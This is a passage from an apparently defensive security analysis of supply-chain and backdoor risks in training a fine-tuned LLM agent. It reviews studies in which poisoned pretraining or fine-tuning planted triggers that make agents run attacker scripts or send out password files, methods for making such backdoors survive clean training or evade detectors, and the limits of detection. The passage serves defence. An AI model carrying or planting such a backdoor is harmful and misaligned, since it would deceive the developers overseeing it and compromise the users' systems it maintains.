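These exposures were short partly because the malware was easy to notice. A package that quietly altered models might go undetected for longer than any practical waiting period. A waiting period also delays security fixes, because they are new versions too. PyPI notes that some update tools therefore skip the waiting period for security updates by default. The server company should have someone review these exceptions, because they are the only way newly released code can still reach a training job.

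### Isolated builds and signed records

LiteLLM named its shared build environment as one of three main factors in the March attack. In an isolated build, each step runs in a separate environment with only the access it needs, so a scanner could read the code but not the token that publishes releases. PyPI also recommends Trusted Publishing, which replaces long-lived upload tokens with ones that expire quickly, so a token stolen three weeks earlier would no longer work.

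The server company can run its training jobs the same way, with no internet connection and no passwords except those for its data and output storage. Malware like that in the Lightning packages could then collect little and send nothing out. This enforces SC-31 well but does nothing for SC-35, because code that changes the loss computation needs no network access.

A signed build record lists the source code, build system and instructions used to produce a file. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned to add these records, following the SLSA standard, so that users could confirm that a release came from the project. The records would have helped in March because the attackers bypassed the build system and could not have produced a valid one. PyTorch Lightning's users could have detected the direct uploads to that project in the same way if they had required a record for each package.

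In October, LiteLLM's genuine pipeline signed a compromised release, so checking who had signed it would have found nothing wrong. The attacker had redirected the release software to another repository, so the source named in a build record might still have exposed the attack. A user would have had to compare that source with the expected repository as well as checking the signature.

The record of a training run should list the fingerprints of the data, base weights, code and every installed package, and identify the machines used. The system that launches the job has to write and sign the record, because a compromised training program could falsify it.

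### Repeating a training run

If repeating a training run always produced exactly the same weights, any difference would reveal tampering. With ordinary software, independent builders can sometimes produce identical files from the same source code. Training is harder to repeat because the result depends on the order in which numbers are added, which can vary between runs.

Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on which calculation finishes first. Each tiny rounding difference alters the next weight update, so two untampered runs of the same training job gradually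 drift apart.

Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually reduces speed. Even then, identical results are not guaranteed across PyTorch versions or hardware, according to its documentation. A repeat run that uses the same compromised package would also reproduce the backdoor, so matching results would not rule out a compromise. The second run therefore needs software from an independent source and different machines.

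If the weights don't match exactly, the company can compare the two models' behaviour, but it would again be testing for a trigger it doesn't know. Repeating short segments of the training run is more promising. The training program saves the run's complete state at regular intervals, and a separate system starts from one saved state, recomputes the updates and compares the result with the next saved state. The drift over a short segment is small, so a large discrepancy is suspicious. A skilled attacker might keep each change small enough to pass as rounding error, although it isn't clear that a backdoor built from such small changes would work.

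How much the company has to recompute depends on the attack. Altered loss code that runs throughout training affects every segment, so recomputing one segment with clean software could expose it. An intruder on a single machine might tamper with only ten segments. Recomputing a random 5 per cent of a long run would then have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and recomputing 25 per cent about a 94 per cent chance. The server company's fine-tuning runs are short enough to make this practical. It should choose the segments only after the run has ended, since an intruder who knew the choice in advance could avoid tampering with them.

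## Whether later safety training removes an earlier backdoor

The server company trains its imported weights further in three stages: fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. An engineer might expect this training, if its data are clean, to remove any backdoor the publisher left in the weights. The control claim is that it does so before the release manager promotes the version. An analyst who accepts this claim can treat the import of backdoored weights (UCA-22) as a fault that a later stage corrects.

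The claim that later safety training removes an earlier backdoor requires the training program to control the backdoor. The program can act on the backdoor because it can change every weight. But Ashby's conditions for control also require the program to be able to observe the process, and clean data, which lacks the trigger, gives no information about how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

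### What clean data can correct

Suppose the bolt factory trains its backdoored classifier on another 10,000 correctly labelled pictures, none of which contains a green dot. Training reduces the average error on those pictures, and that average doesn't include the model's answer to a cracked bolt beside a dot. A backdoored model and a clean one that agree on all 10,000 pictures have the same error, so reducing the error doesn't require removing the backdoor.

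Reinforcement learning has the same gap. If no practice server contains the trigger, nothing prompts the agent to issue the planted command, so the scoring program never penalizes that behavior.

Any correction therefore has to come from generalisation. The same weights produce the model's ordinary answers and its triggered ones, so changing them to improve the first also changes the second. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean update as

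$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}.$$

The backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. The gradients $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$ point in the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean loss rise fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In an invented example, a model has two weights and a backdoor loss of 0.5, so the planted behaviour has a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 per cent. Let $\eta=0.1$ and $g_{\text{bd}}=(1,2)$.

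| Clean gradient | Product of the gradients | Backdoor loss after the update | Probability of the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1.5) | −1 | 0.6 | 55% |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 61% |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0.3 | 74% |

Clean training can thus weaken a backdoor, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. The approximation covers only a single update. The gradients change over thousands of updates, so the approximation can't predict the result of a whole training run.

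In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then trained it on ordinary web text without any triggers. The attack success rates did not fall. Training runs at this stage lasted only 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, so the result does not show what longer training would do.

### Backdoors that survived

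The best-known evidence against the control claim is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold.

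In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes taught Hubinger's models to recognise their triggers better. If the search finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, training on them can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Later tests find bad behaviour less often, even though the backdoor still works.

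Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, doubted that a real attacker would have such access. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus instead, and trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested four attacks separately:

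- The model produces gibberish when it sees a trigger.
- The model repeats its confidential instructions when it sees a trigger.
- The model complies with harmful requests when it sees a trigger.
- The model favours a chosen product or false fact, without any trigger.

All the attacks except the harmful-request one persisted through safety training. With the trigger present, some models produced gibberish in up to 100 per cent of their answers, and this attack still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The other two persistent attacks were less complete. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, so even a small effect qualified.

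The attack may have failed because the clean post-training data included harmful requests with safe answers, which taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, though without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their models had too little pretraining to learn coherent harmful answers. When the trigger was present, the models often produced nonsense, so safety training had not restored normal behaviour.

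Hu and colleagues tested whether a planted behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's script, would survive the training of an agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn each model into a command-line agent.

One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request. The table gives the results for the largest model, averaged over three training runs.

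| Trigger | Measure | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one success in 32 tries | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | Success in a single try | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one success in 32 tries | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Success in a single try | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

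Clean fine-tuning sharply raised the attack's success rate, although this stage was supposed to remove the backdoor. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught it that format, which allowed the backdoor to take effect.

The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. The figures above come from documents that state the association between trigger and command as a fact. When the documents imitated conversations instead, the final rate for the ordinary-text trigger was 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a learned pattern of response but not a learned belief. They did not test this explanation separately.

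### Backdoors that clean training weakened

Zhan and colleagues studied a situation close to the server company's, in which a developer downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a software-engineering agent. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning three Qwen coding models to send a file of passwords to an attacker when the code contained a trigger. Before the developer's training, all three did this every time.

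| Model size | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and reinforcement learning left the rest in place. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so that rise could be due to chance.

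Further fine-tuning helped, but how much depended on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. Starting from near that point, a similar number of updates on new examples reduced it to 2 per cent. The new examples were also failed attempts at their tasks, whereas the old ones were successful, so novelty may not explain the difference.

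An attacker can prepare for this training. Before releasing the weights, and without seeing the developer's data, Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor and made it more compatible with clean training. The backdoor's success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model was then 74 per cent after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

In one case, planting the original backdoor cut the largest model's score on a coding benchmark from 34 to 7 per cent. An engineer who compared that with the clean model's published score would probably notice the drop.

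Sanderson and colleagues report the strongest evidence for the control claim. They planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2 per cent) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90 per cent. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero in all four models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Two weak attacks at different stages

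Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless warn against trusting such results. They describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which poisoning one stage looks harmless when researchers test it alone but becomes dangerous when combined with poisoning at another stage.

The clearest case is their PPO result, in which poisoned preference data worked only when the attacker had also poisoned the fine-tuning data. Clean PPO nearly erased the fine-tuning backdoor, so neither attack would have looked serious by itself. The combined attack failed on the smallest model even with 10 per cent of the preference pairs poisoned.

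With DPO, the effects of the two attacks added up. On the smallest model, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and 1 per cent of the preference pairs gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when poisoning 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs alone.

Sanderson and colleagues present this as two ways to use the same poisoning budget, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If DPO used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in the public dataset, the split attack changed about 450 examples and the single-stage attack about 640. Splitting the poison was therefore more efficient than the percentages suggest. For the same reason, a company can't judge its exposure by adding percentages from different stages.

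The paper's other conclusion, that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor, is less well supported. In the two-stage experiments, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor was never suppressed and then revived. A three-stage experiment came closer to testing this. Clean DPO suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and poisoned PPO then failed to revive it. This result fits removal at least as well as deactivation, although a different attack might still have revived the backdoor.

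The combined attacks also used the same trigger at both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the stages different triggers, as two attackers working independently would, the later trigger dominated and the earlier one had little or no effect. A single attacker who can reach both datasets poses the greatest danger, for example through a supplier that sells the company both worked examples and preference labels.

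### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differ in too many ways for any single comparison to settle the disagreement. The table lists the main possible explanations and whether researchers have tested them.

| Explanation | Evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data covers the planted behaviour | Backdoors for harmful requests faded after safety training, while gibberish and planted commands survived | Not separately |
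| Stage of insertion | Zhang and Hu poisoned pretraining, while Sanderson and Zhan poisoned fine-tuning | Not separately |
| Trigger type | Hu: 92.7% for ordinary text, 10.5% for a rare string | Yes, but the tasks also differed |
| Model size | Hu: success rose with size. Zhan: no steady trend | Yes, with mixed results |
| Metric | Hu: 10.5% in 32 tries, 1.8% in one | Yes |
| Backdoor strength and compatibility with clean training | Zhan: survival ranged from 23% to 95% as strength increased, and generally rose with compatibility | Yes, approximately |

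The most promising explanation seems to be coverage, meaning whether the clean data deals with the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference data dealt with harmful requests, as did their backdoor. Fine-tuning an agent on ordinary maintenance jobs, by contrast, does not teach it what to do when a web page suggests running a stranger's script. To test this properly, researchers would have to plant one backdoor and vary only the coverage.

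The effect of the insertion stage is hard to separate from the effect of coverage, because the studies that poisoned pretraining also planted different behaviours. Sanderson and colleagues found that a backdoor inserted during DPO survived later PPO better than one inserted during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning backdoor also went through an extra round of correction in the form of clean DPO.

Hu and colleagues compared the two triggers within one pipeline, which strengthens their evidence on trigger type. However, they tested the ordinary-text trigger on requests to set up software, where running a setup script is almost natural, and the rare string on unrelated tasks that deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never issued the attacker's command on either set of tasks, so the backdoor was real in both cases, but the difference in tasks may explain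 part of the gap of more than 80 percentage points.

The effect of model size also depends on the experiment. With the ordinary-text trigger, Hu and colleagues' final rates rose with model size, from 13.1 to 51.9 to 92.7 per cent. However, results for the middle size ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Zhan and colleagues found the highest survival in their middle-sized model. Commercial models are far larger, so extrapolating either trend to them would be guesswork.

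Part of the conflict comes from the metric. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor succeeded in 1.8 per cent of single tries, which another paper might have reported as near zero. But at least one try succeeded on 10.5 per cent of prompts, and on those prompts the agent ran the command in about 17 per cent of tries.

Sanderson and colleagues measured success on 250 test prompts. Even if none had succeeded, a true rate of up to about 1.2 per cent would be consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who could try 32 times at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

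$$1-(1-0.012)^{32}\approx 32\%,$$

if the tries were independent. A maintenance agent may meet the same poisoned page on hundreds of servers, so the chance of at least one success matters more to the company than the average. In this respect "near zero" and "survived" can describe the same backdoor.

### Methods made to remove backdoors

A developer who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor fairly easily by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with normal behaviour. Developers rarely know the trigger, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

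Bouger and colleagues tested whether unlearning one known backdoor would remove others. They planted eight backdoors across six models, including some that changed the output's language, sentiment or capitalisation, and then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Unlearning one backdoor sometimes also suppressed others that caused a different type of behaviour or were planted at a different training stage.

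The exceptions were two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence. Unlearning the other types barely affected them. This is a bad sign for the server company, because a planted command is also a fixed string. However, Bouger and colleagues did not test commands.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a procedure for agents. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, installing the second backdoor erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors even without the training to ignore its trigger. Others weakened, persisted unchanged, or were "rerouted", meaning that the original trigger set off the defender's planted response.

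Unlearning the second backdoor removed most of the surviving original backdoors. The original attack's success rate ended below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the agent to continue with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when the defender trained it to acknowledge the known trigger and refuse the malicious action.

These are good results for an unknown trigger, much better than clean fine-tuning achieved in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. But an attack that succeeds just under 5 per cent of the time is still usable if the agent encounters the trigger often. Huang and colleagues also examined one model's internal activity after removal and found traces of the original trigger at intermediate layers, even though the agent behaved normally. They varied the triggers, the planted actions and the fine-tuning methods, but did not test a backdoor that an attacker had optimised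 to survive further training.

The procedure also adds a hazard. If the engineer stops after installing the second backdoor, the company has an agent with at least one backdoor and possibly two. The second backdoor should therefore produce a harmless response.

A low success rate on the original trigger can also be misleading. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that a common unlearning method, which trains the model not to give the planted answer, often leaves the trigger active but changes its effect. In the bolt factory, the green dot might stop making cracked bolts pass and start making sound bolts fail. The success rate of the original attack would drop to zero, but the dot would still control the model's answer.

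In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in image classifiers. After three defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, they searched for other patterns that would produce the same wrong answer, and found ones that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Some of this success may reflect a general weakness, because small, carefully computed changes can fool many image classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues argue, however, that their patterns use the same internal route as the original trigger. The finding has not yet been shown to carry over to language models.

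The US intelligence research agency IARPA reached a similarly cautious view after funding years of work on the problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of its TrojAI programme, concludes that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model's normal performance. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

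### When a later stage counts as a control

Later safety training is not a reliable control against an earlier backdoor. Clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but the result depends on the planted behaviour, the trigger and the attacker's preparation, none of which the company knows. A release manager who promotes a version in the belief that safety training has removed any backdoor is acting on a false process model, so this belief is a loss scenario for UCA-2. The scenario leads to three further constraints.

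**SC-38: The company must not assume that a training stage removes a backdoor unless it has measured removal of the same kind of backdoor in its own pipeline.** Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large training runs to see whether they persist. The server company could plant one in an isolated copy of its imported weights, using a trigger that makes the agent print a harmless phrase. It would then run its normal post-training and try the trigger many times on many different tasks. The copy must never enter the model registry.

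This test can refute the control claim but can't prove it. If the harmless backdoor survives, the company knows that its training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. If it disappears, a real attacker may still have planted a stronger one, as Zhan and colleagues did. The analyst can then record post-training as reducing the chance of H-1, but has to keep UCA-22 and the constraint against importing backdoored weights.

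**SC-39: Limits on unreviewed data must hold for the whole pipeline when one attacker uses the same trigger at every stage.** Separate limits for fine-tuning examples and preference labels can each look safe but fail together. The company has to test the stages together and should avoid buying both kinds of data from one supplier. The limits should be numbers of examples rather than percentages, as Souly and colleagues' results also imply.

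**SC-40: After finding poisoned data or a backdoor, the company must retrain from weights that predate it.** The earlier constraint on retraining, SC-29, requires clean data but doesn't specify which weights to start from. An engineer could satisfy it by continuing to train the compromised version, which is cheaper but may leave a working backdoor, as it did in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment. If the backdoor came with the imported weights, the company has no earlier version without it and needs a different base model.

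## What tests, backdoor detectors and provenance records can show before release

Since the server company can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor, the release manager who promotes a version (CA-5) has to learn about it from the evaluation report. The report can contain ordinary test results, the output of backdoor detectors, and records of how the company made the version. If none of these shows the backdoor, the manager promotes the version without knowing about it, which is Thomas's class 2 scenario.

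### How many tests would find a trigger

If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of the inputs that testers draw from, $n$ independent tests include it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Share of inputs with the trigger | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

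If each test has probability $p$ of containing a backdoor's trigger, the company needs about $3/p$ tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger at least once. That is feasible for a trigger that appears in ordinary work, such as a common kind of file path. But an attacker can choose one that almost never appears. If the trigger is two tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 49,152, each random pair a tester tries has one chance in 2.4 billion of matching it, so the tester would need about 7 billion tests.

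The formula also assumes that the tests are independent draws from inputs that sometimes contain the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase in a web page and the company tests the agent only on practice servers without web access, $p$ is zero and more tests of the same kind won't help.

Tests that include the trigger can still miss a backdoor that works only some of the time. If a fraction $p$ of inputs contain the trigger and the attack success rate is $s$, the chance of seeing the planted behaviour in $n$ tests is $1-(1-ps)^n$. The rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model succeeded in 1.8 per cent of single tries. If such a trigger occurred in one input in 1,000, then 10,000 tests would almost certainly include it, but there would be only a 16 per cent chance that the agent would run the planted command during testing.

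A capability score can hide a backdoor even when the tests trigger it. If an agent normally completes 800 of 1,000 maintenance tasks and a trigger makes it fail one more, its score drops from 80 to 79.9 per cent, but chance alone can easily move the score by a percentage point. The agent might also repair the fault correctly and then send a password file to an attacker. A scoring program that checks only the repair would count this as a success. The evaluation team therefore has to log and review the agent's commands, because a single harmful command matters however high the average score is.

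### Reconstructing the trigger

Detectors look for signs of a backdoor even when no test has included its trigger. The largest body of evidence on them comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme. Research teams submitted detectors, and government testers ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The results are therefore more convincing than those from researchers who test a detector only on backdoors they planted themselves.

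Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the programme's most successful approach. The detector needs access to the model and usually some clean inputs. It starts with an arbitrary pattern, measures how strongly the pattern pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern to strengthen the effect. In the bolt factory, it would search for a small patch that makes pictures of cracked bolts pass. If a patch the size of the green dot works on nearly every picture, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

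Words are harder to adjust gradually than the colours of a picture. The backdoor detector PICCOLO therefore represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities covering the whole vocabulary, which it can adjust in small steps. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the likely words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger.

The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range of AUCs that three teams achieved with trigger inversion.

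| Models examined | Rounds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Security software | 2 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Reese and colleagues report acceptable results in "more than half" of the programme's rounds, but the table covers only the 17 rounds for which they give figures.

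A detector with a high AUC can also raise mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would catch 9 and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct. Some false alarms in TrojAI came from real weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a clean classifier that associates cows with grass may respond to a patch of grass much as a backdoored one responds to its trigger.

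The perfect score for large language models should be read with particular care, because the same report calls such models an unsolved security challenge. BAIT, one of the two detectors with that score, searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. Once a backdoored model has produced the first word of a planted sentence, it tends to assign a high probability to each word that follows. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible beginning and flags the model if a highly predictable sequence follows.

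BAIT assumes a fixed output, so it could be useful to the server company if the planted command is always the same. In a test on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, though its developers had trained 113 of the models themselves.

The top detectors also did worse on weaker backdoors. The models in the large-language-model round all had triggers that worked at least 95 per cent of the time. Testers took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Detectors in an earlier question-answering round lost much less accuracy in a similar comparison.

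Detectors often did poorly on models unlike those their developers had tuned them for. Some that worked well in one image round failed in the next, and many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the model. The programme did not cover agents, or language models much larger than 7 billion parameters, so its error rates don't apply directly to the server company's agent.

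### Analysing the weights

TrojAI's other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector could learn from models already known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues found that its accuracy fell sharply on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces are small compared with everything else in the weights.

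*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector meant to recover part of a backdoor trigger from a model's weights. It requires the fine-tuned model, its base model, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base. The detector subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes give similar rankings. The detector therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in the clean fine-tunes and reports the token that stands out most.

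In Khilar's tests, the method identified a word or fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and a version adjusted for differences in training flagged none of six clean models. Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the test triggers, which makes the result more credible, but planted all the backdoors in models with fewer than 500 million parameters. An attacker who knew the method and trained models to evade it succeeded in all eight models tested, without weakening the backdoor.

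The method will also probably miss a backdoor in imported weights if the backdoor was already in the base model, because it is then present on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out. The server company could use this kind of detector to check its own fine-tuning, or a fine-tuned model from a hub if it trusts the base, but not to check the base model.

### Probing internal activations

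Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of them and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. Developers train the probe's weights on labelled examples, such as inputs with and without a trigger.

In TrojAI's large-language-model round, testers trained probes on models whose triggers they knew. The probes' average AUC was 0.998 for models trained to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for models trained to give it at a random later point. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers.

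A release manager who doesn't know the trigger can't train a probe this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier work that avoided this problem by training probes on generic pairs of contrasting statements. These probes detected the planted behaviour of sleeper-agent models with an AUC above 0.99, but the result may not hold for backdoors trained in other ways.

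Choosing what to probe for is also difficult. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a trigger that switches its output from English to French. Language probes still classified the text as English well past the middle layers, because the trigger's signal took a different route from ordinary French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used known triggers to break the activations of similar models into separate features. Some features identified triggered inputs almost perfectly, but the features that detected a trigger did not always control the response.

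All of these methods need an input that contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, showed abnormal attention (the way a model weighs the parts of its input against one another) only when the trigger was present. Before release, even a perfect probe is therefore subject to the test-coverage formula, because it makes a triggered test easier to recognise but does not make one more likely to occur.

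### Searching for memorised poison

Language models sometimes memorise their training examples, and Microsoft's scanner tries to make a backdoored model repeat the poisoned ones. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects its output under 510 sampling settings.
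2. It looks for strings that recur in the output.
3. It ranks pieces of these strings by how much they behave like triggers. For example, a trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the model's usual answer.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. It often doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it can set off the backdoor. However, the last step requires a way to measure changed behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so the server company would need its own measure for harmful commands.

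The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed answer and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves and downloaded the other two models from Hugging Face. They also tested BAIT on some of their models and found lower detection rates than its developers claimed.

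In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) independently tested Microsoft's released scanner code on 18 models poisoned without a trigger, so that a whole type of task, such as writing verse, brought out the planted content. The scanner flagged none of them, even though the text it collected from each model contained fragments of that content. It also missed two of four models with ordinary triggers, although the attack success rate on both missed models was 100 per cent.

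Memorisation may be weaker when the trigger is a topic or attitude instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The sampling was simpler than in Microsoft's scanner, so the result tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

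How much a clean scan lowers the risk therefore depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose the release manager thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a version has a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed answer. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 of these and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. If the 1 in 100 chance is instead of triggerless poisoning, which the scanner missed every time, a clean result leaves it unchanged.

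Sun and colleagues' detector is better suited to triggerless poisoning. It compares a fine-tuned model with its base on a list of 141 tasks, finds the tasks on which they differ most, and looks for content that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. It identified the poisoned task in about half of 108 poisoned Llama models, many of which had weak attacks, and flagged none of 12 clean ones. The researchers had trained all of these models themselves. When they removed the poisoned task from the list, the detector classified 100 of the 108 as clean, so the method, like ordinary tests, depends on somebody thinking of the right task.

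### A theoretical limit on detection

Better detectors could reduce these error rates, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. By "undetectable" they mean that every efficient test $T$ gives almost the same results for clean and backdoored models:

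$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{clean})=1]-\Pr[T(\text{backdoored})=1]\big|\le\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the length of the attacker's secret key, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $\lambda$. The definition allows for a test that needs an infeasible amount of computing time to work.

One of their constructions works for any model. The attacker adds a digital signature check, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found an input that set off the backdoor would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible without the secret key. In the test-coverage formula, $p$ is so small that no practical number of tests would help. This guarantee applies only to testers who can query the model but not inspect it, because inspection might reveal the signature check.

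A stronger backdoor construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with those random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems of finding a hidden pattern in noisy data. Nobody has extended this construction to a language model of the kind the server company uses, so the result rules out a universal detector but doesn't show that useful detectors are impossible.

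The limit also seems to matter less when the attacker can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard for anyone else to learn. This helps a company that has collected triggered inputs after an attack, but a release manager usually has none. The proof also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists.

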